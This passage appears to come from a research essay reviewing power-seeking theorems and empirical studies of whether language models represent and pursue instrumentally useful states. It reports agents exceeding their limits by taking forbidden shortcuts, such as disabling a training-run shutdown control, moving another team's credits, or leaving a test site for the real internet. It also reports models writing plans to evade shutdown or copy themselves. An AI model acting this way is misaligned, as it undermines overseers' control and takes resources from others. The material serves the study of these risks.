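Turner and Tadepalli begin with the agent's first move: up, down, left, right or a jump. Suppose each move has a fixed reward, and the agent learns these rewards over 100 trials, mostly repeating the best move so far but sometimes trying another. If it tries another move on a share $\epsilon$ of its trials, its chance of never trying the best move is at most $(1-\epsilon/4)^{100}$, which is about 8% for $\epsilon = 0.1$. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this learner is retargetable four times over from "down" to the other four moves, so it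 tends to learn one of those. But if every move except "down" were fatal, the learner would tend to kill the player, so a tendency over actions can favor the opposite choice from a tendency over outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli then suppose that the reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, and that any screen can have any reward. They also prove that an agent that maximises this reward is retargetable at least $n$ times over, where $n$ is the number of final screens that require leaving the room divided by the number that don't, rounded down. They don't count the screens, but the ratio must be very large, since leaving gives access to other rooms, more items and more scores.

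They have only heuristic arguments about learning algorithms that people actually use. They suppose that the reward is the sum of the values of the items the agent is carrying at the end, which can be keys, swords, torches and amulets. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room. No choice of item values can make it leave, because a reward that the agent never encounters can't affect what it learns.

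An algorithm that can also explore the next three rooms could find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli reason that if it stays in the first room, it must value the key more than the sword, and swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. However, their list of what the agent could be carrying at the end includes a sword and a key together. An agent that could reliably finish with both would leave the first room regardless of what each item was worth, so the swap matters only for an agent that can finish with only one.

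A simplified version of the game makes the effect of exploration easier to see. Suppose the agent can keep only one item, the first room contains only the key, and the agent always takes the most valuable item it knows how to get. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four items:

| Items the agent knows how to get | Assignments that make it leave | Times retargetable |
|---|---|---|
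| Key | 0 of 24 | none |
| Key and sword | 12 of 24 | 1 |
| Key, sword and torch | 16 of 24 | 2 |
| All four | 18 of 24 | 3 |

A far-sighted agent that knows none, one, two or three of the hub's endings goes right in the same numbers of orders as in the other case. In both cases, each new outcome the agent can reach on demand adds another swap that would redirect it.

Turner and Tadepalli put Go-Explore, an algorithm that remembers the places it has discovered and how to get back to them, at the far end of the scale. They think it is probably retargetable across the whole first level. They also speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since a useful algorithm has to work for many tasks. That is plausible, but their evidence from learning algorithms is a comparison of DQN with Go-Explore in one game, and the two algorithms differ in other ways besides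 how much they explore.

### Whether the larger set lies behind POWER

Leaving the first room gives access to more final screens, but it isn't clearly power-seeking. As at any other doorway, a player who knows a safe way out has almost as much POWER inside the room as just outside it. Ending up in a larger set of outcomes goes together with power-seeking at a fork that the agent can't undo, but not always at a doorway or where the more powerful route is a detour. Turner and Tadepalli say only that states with high POWER "generally" allow larger sets of outcomes.

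The size of a set also depends on how someone divides the world into states. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to theorems of this kind, and his later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, includes an example he calls Dreamland. In this example, a large network of states replaces an environment's single shutdown state. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it, and can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the structure of the agent's options elsewhere. The theorem about optimal actions then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

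The same change reverses the result in the six-state environment. If the dead end becomes a room with ten beds, and the agent can settle in any of them, POWER there approaches 10/11 for a far-sighted agent with independent uniform rewards. Going right is then optimal for about 23% of reward functions (3/13), down from 75%.

Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. They can accept that agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers could avoid the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. But then we can no longer predict what agents will do from the number of states, as the original argument about shutdown did. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second reply, which does seem more reasonable. An agent that cares about the world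 outside the bedroom has no reason to prefer one bed to another, so it treats the ten beds as one outcome. To apply the theorem to a real agent, we would therefore need to know which differences between outcomes matter to it, and reward-free learning doesn't determine that.

Even with the outcomes settled, Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may have limited predictive value, because power can't always rank an agent's available futures.

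### Goals that fit the training

Designers don't choose goals at random, and training rules out many possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether trained agents would still tend to avoid shutdown. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training, and they represent this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the designers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training are optimal.

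For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fitted its behaviour. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem is about a state the agent has never visited. One action there shuts the agent down, the others keep it running, and none leads back to any state from training. Krakovna and Kramar argue that rearranging the rewards of unvisited states does not change the rewards the agent received in training, so the rearranged goal is still compatible with its training.

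They then consider a *recurrent state*, meaning one that the agent can keep returning to. Let $V$ be the expected discounted number of visits to it, counting a visit on the next step as 1. Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the reward for shutdown and $r_{\text{rec}}$ the reward for the recurrent state, both positive. If shutting down is optimal, then

$$r_{\text{off}} \;\ge\; V\, r_{\text{rec}}$$

If $V > 1$, this means that $r_{\text{off}} > r_{\text{rec}}$. After we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth only $r_{\text{rec}}$, while visiting the recurrent state is worth $V\, r_{\text{off}}$, which is more. Each recurrent state with $V > 1$ allows such a swap, so if there are $n$ of them, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in each orbit, not counting ties, lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

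More states qualify as the agent becomes more far-sighted. For example, if the agent needs ten steps to reach a state and ten more for each return, $V$ is about 0.59 at a discount rate of 0.9, which is too low for the state to qualify, and about 9.6 at a rate of 0.99, which is high enough.

Part of the result comes from the agent receiving the reward for shutdown only once, whereas a terminal state in Turner and colleagues' model provides its reward forever. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is one state where the agent can stay, and the two rewards are independent and uniform. At a discount rate of 0.99, the agent will shut down for only 0.5% of goals, compared with 50% if the shutdown state kept providing its reward.

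Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the environment is finite, rewards are not negative, the discount rate is high and the new situation is cut off from the old ones. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. The random choice is the most doubtful assumption, because the share $n/(n+1)$ describes the agent's likely behaviour only if rearranged versions of a goal are about equally likely.

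### Known states without a reward

Krakovna and Kramar divide states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. Reward-free learning would add a third group of states, which the agent knows how to reach but which had no reward when it learned about them. Their paper doesn't cover this case, so the following conclusions are inferences from their definitions.

Such knowledge makes the theorem more realistic in one way. The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in an environment it has never seen, which is hard to believe. An agent that has explored the environment without reward could plan in it. If it knows three of ten suitable recurrent states, it has three possible reasons to stay on, and the guaranteed share is 3/4. If it knows all ten, the share is 10/11.

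In another way, knowing the environment's structure makes training a better guide to the agent's goal. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a workshop. A door leads to a landing, where it can either shut itself down or go into a garden and stay there. The agent never opens the door during training. At a discount rate of 0.9, staying in the workshop is worth 9 from the next step on. If the agent's goal also gave a single reward of 5 for shutdown and nothing for the garden, opening the door would be worth about 4, so never opening it fits this goal. If the goal instead gave 5 for every step in the garden and nothing for shutdown, opening the door would be worth about 40. An agent that had this goal and knew about the garden would have left the workshop.

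What the agent's behaviour reveals about its goal therefore depends on what it knew. Staying in the workshop rules out goals that value the garden highly if the agent knew about the garden and could have gone there, but not if it knew nothing about the garden. The example also shows a gap in the theorem. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get from the new states back to the training states, but the theorem also requires that the agent couldn't have gained by going from the training states to the new ones.

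The most worrying case combines both effects. Suppose the agent explores the garden without reward, and its designers then lock the garden door while they train it to work in the workshop. The designers can't tell from its behaviour in training how much it values the garden, and it will already know how to get there if someone unlocks the door.

The outcome also depends on how the agent values a state that never had a reward. If it treats a missing reward as zero, it has no reason to prefer the garden to shutdown, and ties don't count in the theorem. An agent that estimates rewards from features will instead value the garden by how much it resembles places where it has received rewards, so the value isn't drawn at random in either case.

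### Reward and the goals of trained agents

Turner raised a more basic objection in the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", which Turner and Tadepalli summarise in a footnote. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses rewards to adjust a network's parameters, making some actions more likely and others less likely. The resulting network doesn't necessarily pursue reward, or even represent it. The theorems about optimal policies, however, describe agents that get as much reward as possible.

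The objection is weaker against the retargetability theorem, because $p$ can stand for the whole training process. If swapping two rewards in training reliably swaps what trained agents do, the theorem applies, whatever the agents' goals are. Turner has pointed out that researchers could test this in simulated environments by training agents on rearranged rewards. If the agents' behaviour doesn't change with the rewards, retargetability can't be why these agents seek power.

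Turner became much more critical of his own results. In May 2023 he added a note to his online explanation of the 2021 theorems, calling the explanation correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He later wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving theorems about power-seeking. He was less critical of the paper with Tadepalli, which he thought might apply to realistic agents and training processes. He objects to people using the mathematics to draw conclusions about systems it doesn't describe, but he has not withdrawn the mathematics of either paper.

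He also came to distrust arguments that count possibilities and assume that training will probably find one of the more numerous kind. He borrows an example from other critics, in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems and then solved new ones correctly. The number of functions that fit those 992 problems perfectly has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of them give wrong answers to most other problems. If training had picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly have failed on new problems.

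Krakovna and Kramar's assumption of a random choice is open to the same criticism, because they count goals that fit the training much as this argument counts functions. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong*, an online version of Turner's essay, replies that the people best known for counting arguments don't endorse counting functions. One could instead count settings of a network's parameters, which is closer to what training searches through, but Turner doubts that anyone understands those settings well enough.

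Training can favor the solution people want, as with the addition network, or one they don't want, as in CoinRun. Counting the possible solutions doesn't predict the result in either case. So we need evidence about what training produces to support the premise that an agent's goal isn't a special one that avoids power, and the theorems don't provide that evidence.

### Useful means and actual pursuit

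Like Gallow, Thorstad separates what would help an agent from what it will pursue. Gallow mentioned the time and risk involved in getting rich, but Thorstad's reason is that agents have several goals. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Reward functions can express such scruples by giving a low reward to the state after the robbery. But in a theorem about rearranged rewards, the version with scruples is only one member of an orbit. An agent acts on the values it has, and the rearranged versions have no influence on it, which Thorstad calls "motivational inertness". He imagines someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list means that many more rearrangements favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person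 any more likely to commit one.

Defenders can answer that they use rearrangements to measure how easily a designer could go wrong, and don't claim that the rearrangements influence the agent. But that measure becomes less informative as the designer learns more about the training. Thorstad thinks a capable agent with imperfect but reasonable training would need far less than perfect moral learning to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity. Whether he is right depends on training methods, so counting rearrangements can't settle it.

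He also objects to the step from avoiding shutdown to taking control of resources or people. Turner and colleagues offer that step as a conjecture, and the theorems don't establish it. An agent in the hub can reach three endings, but that harms nobody unless one of them is harmful or someone else needed the hub.

### Knowledge that serves any goal

POWER is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. Thorstad notes that the theorems are equally compatible with an agent that puts itself in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Knowledge of structure is just as neutral between goals. If someone wants the agent at the dead end and puts the only reward there, an agent that has learned all six states goes left every time, whereas one that acts at random goes left half the time.

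Retargetability works in both directions, so designers who can redirect a process from the key to the sword can also redirect it back. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that some power-seeking would be welcome, for example if a robot that makes maps for people avoids being switched off by accident. They see the danger in agents whose goals conflict with what people want.

Structural knowledge can also help an agent avoid power. Turner's thesis develops a method called attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals. The method made agents behave conservatively and preserve their future options in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live and die. To calculate this penalty, an agent has to estimate what it could achieve after each action, and a reward-free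 learner with many policies could supply those estimates.

Following an instruction to avoid power also requires knowing the environment's structure, though on a smaller scale. Someone might tell the agent at the start to take whichever action leads to less POWER. If the agent knows that the hub leads to three endings and the dead end to none, it will go left, toward the dead end, but if it has never been past the start, it can only guess.

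## Pretrained language models

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Developers then use *post-training* to teach it to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning. Only post-training uses task rewards, so pretraining looks like reward-free learning on a very large scale. A model that has learned how money, passwords and institutions work presumably knows about many instrumentally useful states, but this doesn't imply that it will try to reach them.

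### What a text predictor learns

If we treat the text so far as the state, adding the next token is a transition. Pretraining makes this sum as small as possible:

$$-\sum_t \log q(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The sum measures only how well the model predicts the text, so a model does equally well by predicting a shipwreck or a safe arrival, as long as that is what comes next.

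To predict well, the model needs a summary of the text so far. According to *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), a finite list of numbers is enough for the best possible next-token prediction if it keeps everything in the past text that helps predict what follows. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes a model's internal states as a space in which histories with similar continuations lie close together. Dayan built the successor representation (SR) on much the same idea.

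*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a small test of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to predict walks on a grid under several constraints. An early layer extracted the summary needed for prediction. This summary was the same for every constraint, so the researchers could interpret it as a shared map of the grid. Later layers turned it into the next-step probabilities for each kind of walk.

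The comparison with the SR fails because an SR belongs to one policy. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes the SR of a fixed policy as a kind of distance in time between states. Text, however, comes from many people with many goals. Suppose thousands of travellers, each with their own random rewards, take the best route through the six-state environment and write accounts of it. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 72.5% of them go right at the start. If a model writes new accounts in the same proportions, the travellers in them will also go right 72.5% of the time. This looks like power-seeking, but the model has only copied how often agents with goals went that way.

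The accounts may also mention what each traveller wanted. The model can then learn which door goes with which goal, information that the random walker's SR does not contain. Text can even state that money is useful. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that the training data include people's schemes for gaining resources and power, and think it reasonable to assume that models can copy and generalise them. A model could therefore learn to describe or imitate power-seeking without inferring anything from the structure of an environment.

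A language model also doesn't act during pretraining, so it can't try things to see what happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that successful trajectories may visit a state more often even if choosing to go there doesn't make success more likely. Suppose the hub's doors are locked and only travellers with a key go there. Their accounts of the hub describe many successes, but a traveller without a key who follows their example will get stuck. A rat or a robot that explored the hub itself would soon discover this.

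### Maps inside language models

Some of the structure that models learn takes the form of a *world geometry*, an arrangement of internal representations in which distances or directions mirror relations in the world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for one in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They used the base versions of Llama-2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so any geometry they found came from pretraining alone. They ran the names of places and of dated things through each model and saved its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes at each layer, for the last token of the name. They then fitted a *linear probe*:

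$$\hat{\mathbf{W}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{W}} \lVert \mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{A}\mathbf{W}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{W}\rVert_2^2$$

Each row of $\mathbf{A}$ holds the activations for one name, the same row of $\mathbf{Y}$ holds its latitude and longitude or its date, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Gurnee and Tegmark found that weighted sums of activations gave estimates of both place and time. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses their data, with 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Its probe, designed to find curves and surfaces as well as straight directions, recovered both time and space from the 7-billion-parameter model.

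Coordinates are a poor guide to usefulness, though. Two villages on either side of a closed border can have almost the same latitude and longitude, but you may not be able to travel between them. A model may well represent the border too, but a probe for coordinates doesn't test this.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, studied connections directly. They placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid, took a random walk over it, and gave the resulting list of words to Llama-3.1-8B. The model could learn which words were neighbours only from the list. Park and colleagues averaged its activations for each word and measured their *Dirichlet energy*:

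$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{i,j}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j \rVert^2$$

Here $A_{i,j}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the average activation for word $i$. The energy is low when neighbours have similar average activations. As the list grew longer, the energy fell, and a plot of the activations came to look like the grid. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid neighbour.

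Copying could explain some of this success, since a model can repeat whatever followed a word last time. After 50 words drawn at random from a grid of 25, the probability that the current word has come up before is $1-(24/25)^{50}$, or about 87%. The model's accuracy didn't follow this formula's curve, but rose slowly at first and then quickly. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result: with longer lists, a model gave higher scores to valid neighbours than to other words in a test designed to rule out mere copying.

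The map in Llama was also distorted, with words near the middle of the grid further apart than words at the edge. Park and colleagues attribute this to the walk visiting the middle more often. A random walker visits well-connected places more, so the spacing may reflect only how often each word occurred, rather than the model recognising useful states.

### Maps that a model doesn't use

A researcher may be able to decode a map that the model doesn't use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that many descriptions of the world may be predictable from the same activations, and an ordinary probe can't show which one the model relies on. They therefore train a model further on many small, artificial datasets and look at how it generalises. If it relies on the true states, it should give matching answers for two inputs that lead to the same state,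 and usually different answers for inputs that lead to different states.

A transformer trained on simulated orbits learned to predict the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. When it was trained further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different law for different sets of data. In the board game Othello and in movements along a line of positions, models tended to group together states that allowed the same legal next moves, even when the states were different.

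That shortcut would make it much harder to recognise instrumentally useful states. A lobby whose three doors all lead to one room that the agent can never leave has the same three legal moves as the hub, so a model that uses only legal moves would treat the two alike. But with independent uniform rewards, POWER is 3/4 at the hub and 1/2 in the lobby. Richens and his colleagues proved that an agent competent at many long-horizon goals must have learned its environment's transitions, but predicting the next token well doesn't require that competence.

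In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested four open, post-trained models on the word grids of Park and colleagues. The models reliably continued a walk through the grid when it was part of their own unfinished reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer a few formatting tokens later, although their activations reflected the grid at least as well as in the first case. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation "inert", meaning that it can be decoded but plays no causal role in the response.

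Lepori and colleagues also gave the models examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two rows further down, and asked them to apply it to a new word. The models got about 40% right on the smaller grid. When the researchers listed each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line but failed on grids. Those were leading models in 2025, and current ones may do better.

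In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal map that guides action in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, as it moved through text mazes towards a goal. A small neural network identified the contents of each cell from the model's activations with about 70% accuracy, compared with 39% for a linear probe on 11-by-11 mazes. The decoded maps showed roughly where the agent and the goal were but represented walls poorly.

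Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best move on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to these maps, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. This suggests that many errors came from an imprecise map. But when they replaced activations to make the model behave as if the agent or goal were elsewhere, its chosen action changed only if they replaced them in all layers at once. Editing a single layer at the tokens from which the probe had decoded the map had no effect. The decoded map is consistent with the model's behaviour, but it's still unclear whether the model uses it to choose moves.

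### The empowerment of language-model agents

Another approach is to ignore the inside of the model and measure how much its actions affect what happens. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, do this with a method called EELMA. They define *effective empowerment* as

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)\right]$$

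where $s_*$ is a state a random number of steps in the future, with later steps less likely. Unlike ordinary empowerment, effective empowerment uses the agent's own action probabilities. In the six-state environment, an agent that always goes from the hub to A has an effective empowerment of 0 there, however much it knows about B and C. If it received random goals and always chose the best ending, the value at $\gamma = 0.9$ would be $0.9 \log_2 3$, or about 1.43 bits. The measure is therefore sensitive to which goals the researchers give the agent, even though the formula contains no goals.

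Counting how often each state follows each action doesn't work well for text, because the same state can have many descriptions. EELMA turns each observation and action into a short list of numbers and trains a network to pick out the real future observation from decoys taken from other runs. The network does this once from the present observation $o_t$ alone and once with the action $a_t$ as well. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores:

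$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(o_t,a_t)^{\top}\psi(o_*) - \phi(o_t)^{\top}\psi(o_*)\right]$$

If knowing the action makes the real future much easier to recognise, the action had a large influence on it. Song and colleagues could calculate true empowerment in small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where its rank correlation with the estimates was between 0.80 and 0.94. When they removed the instruction to reason before acting from the agents' prompts, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and the agents' rewards fell too.

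Song and colleagues also tested four models on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites modelled on real ones. In three of its four areas, models with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The online shop showed no such relationship, perhaps because comparing prices was harder than navigating the site. When all four areas were pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, though estimated empowerment still predicted reward better than simple counts of how varied an agent's behaviour was.

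Models with high empowerment scores did not always do well at the tasks. In the discussion forum, one model scored high on empowerment but did badly at the tasks because it left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs. On a set of customer-service tasks where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models scored higher on empowerment than the larger one because they invented many invalid commands, each with its own error message, which gave them influence over what appeared on the screen without bringing them any closer to a goal.

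The estimates can also identify individual actions as pivotal. In a modified version of the shop's administration site, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could log in. GPT-4o with a short memory did this in 137 of 182 runs. The average estimate was 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. The approximation can be negative even though true mutual information can't. The difference between valid and invalid details was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which makes sense because a username gives no access without the password.

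Logging in here is a good example of moving to an instrumentally useful state, and EELMA found it without anyone labelling it. But the tasks required the agent to log in, so logging in isn't evidence of a general tendency to seek access. A monitor based on EELMA could flag an important step, but a person would still have to judge whether the agent had a good reason to take it.

### OLMo-3 and InstrumentalEval

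Most tests for such tendencies examine what models write. InstrumentalEval (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) has 76 tasks in six categories, including evading shutdown, self-replication and deception. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (October 2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson used it to follow OLMo-3-7B through post-training. The model's developers have released checkpoints, which are saved copies from different stages of training. In post-training, the model learned first from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

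Alparslan and colleagues gave all 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and the *instrumental rate* is the share of responses that scored at least 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a check.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 16–36% | 75.0% |
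| Preference training | 38.2% | 28–49% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% | 55.3% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% | 22–43% | 69.7% |
| Step 1,050 | 18.4% | 11–28% | 80.3% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% | 88.2% |

The decline is better supported than the rise. Between fine-tuning and the final model, 13 tasks changed from instrumental to not instrumental and only 3 changed the other way. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. After preference training, 18 tasks had become instrumental and 8 had stopped being so, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The two judges also agreed least at step 200, where the rate peaked. They agreed on 55% of the responses there, compared with an average of 68.75% over all the checkpoints. Two judges who each flagged about half of the responses at random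 would agree on 50%.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct answers gives a model little direct incentive to gather resources or preserve itself. They limited responses to 1,024 tokens. If later checkpoints reasoned at more length, the limit might have cut off some of their responses before they reached a plan, which could explain part of the decline.

All 16 checkpoints share the same pretraining, and the earliest had already been fine-tuned. The study therefore measures what post-training does to a model that has finished its reward-free learning. The rate of instrumental answers can vary almost fourfold without any change in pretraining, so what the model learned in pretraining doesn't determine how often it gives them. Alparslan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning might make instrumental answers less likely while leaving the underlying representations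 in place.

The benchmark also tests only a model's written answers, not its actions. In one task, the model is given the role of organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks it to include steps that people may not notice immediately. A model that proposes covert steps for this imaginary conference may just be answering the question.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, did test models with no post-training. He added a short passage to the end of each InstrumentalEval task that either encouraged the model to keep itself running and in control of resources or told it to accept oversight. GPT-5.2 then judged the responses from several versions of Qwen3:

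| Model | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, pretrained only | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B, instruction-tuned | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 30B, pretrained only | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B, instruction-tuned | 81.7% | 2.8% |

Pretraining alone was evidently enough for the models to write plans for avoiding shutdown or copying themselves. The instruction-tuned models did so more often than the pretrained ones when encouraged and much less often when discouraged, so post-training made the models more retargetable in both directions. Every version of the prompt included an added passage, so the figures don't show what a pretrained model would write without one. That result would also be hard to interpret, because a pretrained model continues whatever kind of text it receives.

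### Actions instead of answers

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models real tools and seven office-like jobs. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget or disabling the control that would shut down a training run. A program then checked what the agent had done, which avoids some of the problems with using language models as judges. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports that language models judging agents' command logs for power-seeking flagged too much, so the researchers had to revise the judges' instructions.

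The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it in about 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the job and about 1 of 210 if it didn't, which is good evidence that usefulness made a difference. Blocking the official procedure had a larger effect, raising the number of runs with forbidden shortcuts from 4 to 37 out of 210. Telling agents that the job was critical had no effect.

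These results suggest that agents sometimes take control of resources because it helps with their current task. The results don't show that agents prefer states that would help with many other tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also say that such behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

### Knowing about useful states and seeking them

Summerfield and colleagues distinguish *capability*, the ability to perform an act, from *propensity*, the tendency to attempt it. A model may have learned that an administrator's password gives access to a whole system, and be able to use the password, without ever trying to obtain it.

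*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) came closest to measuring knowledge and choice together. It used the game *Little Alchemy 2*, in which players combine elements to create new ones. Some elements are much more useful than others. "Human" leads to 83 new elements, and "alien" to only one. Pan and colleagues call this usefulness "empowerment", although they estimate it from the elements a combination may lead to rather than from the information in an agent's actions.

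Pan and colleagues found a component of Llama-3.1-70B's activations in layer 72 that correlated with this usefulness (r = 0.55). But usefulness had almost no effect on which elements the model chose. It mostly tried elements it hadn't used much, and the best predictors of its choices appeared in the earliest layers. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model settles on a choice before it has processed usefulness. Switching off the component further reduced the small effect of usefulness, so the representation did have some influence on the model's choices. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, gave usefulness more weight than human players did, and it discovered 177 elements in 500 turns, compared with 42 for people and 25 for Llama.

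Llama thus represented something about useful states but hardly used it, which is direct evidence that a model can know about useful states without pursuing them. The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because Pan and colleagues picked the best match from many components. The players' task was to discover as many elements as possible, so o1's choices may show only that it was better at the game.

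An agent can also be drawn to something that is usually useful but has no use in its current environment. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some of their mazes but removed the door it would have opened. GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Nothing in the structure of the maze made the key useful, so such a preference would come from what people write about keys.

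To separate knowledge of a useful state from a tendency to seek it, researchers would have to change only a model's knowledge of that state. They could pretrain two copies of a model on stories about an invented building laid out like the six-state environment. One copy's stories would describe where all three of the hub's doors lead, and the other's would describe only one door. Both sets would mention the hub equally often. After identical post-training, both copies would get the same random goals. If they plan well, the better-informed copy should go right for more of those goals, as an exploring agent would.

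The researchers could then add goals that the model could achieve equally well by going in either direction. If the better-informed copy still went right more often, its goals would not explain its preference for the hub. Repeating the test with the room names swapped would show whether the model was responding to the layout or, as with the key, to a word. No study appears to have done this. Existing experiments compare models after pretraining, and none has varied what the models learned about useful states.
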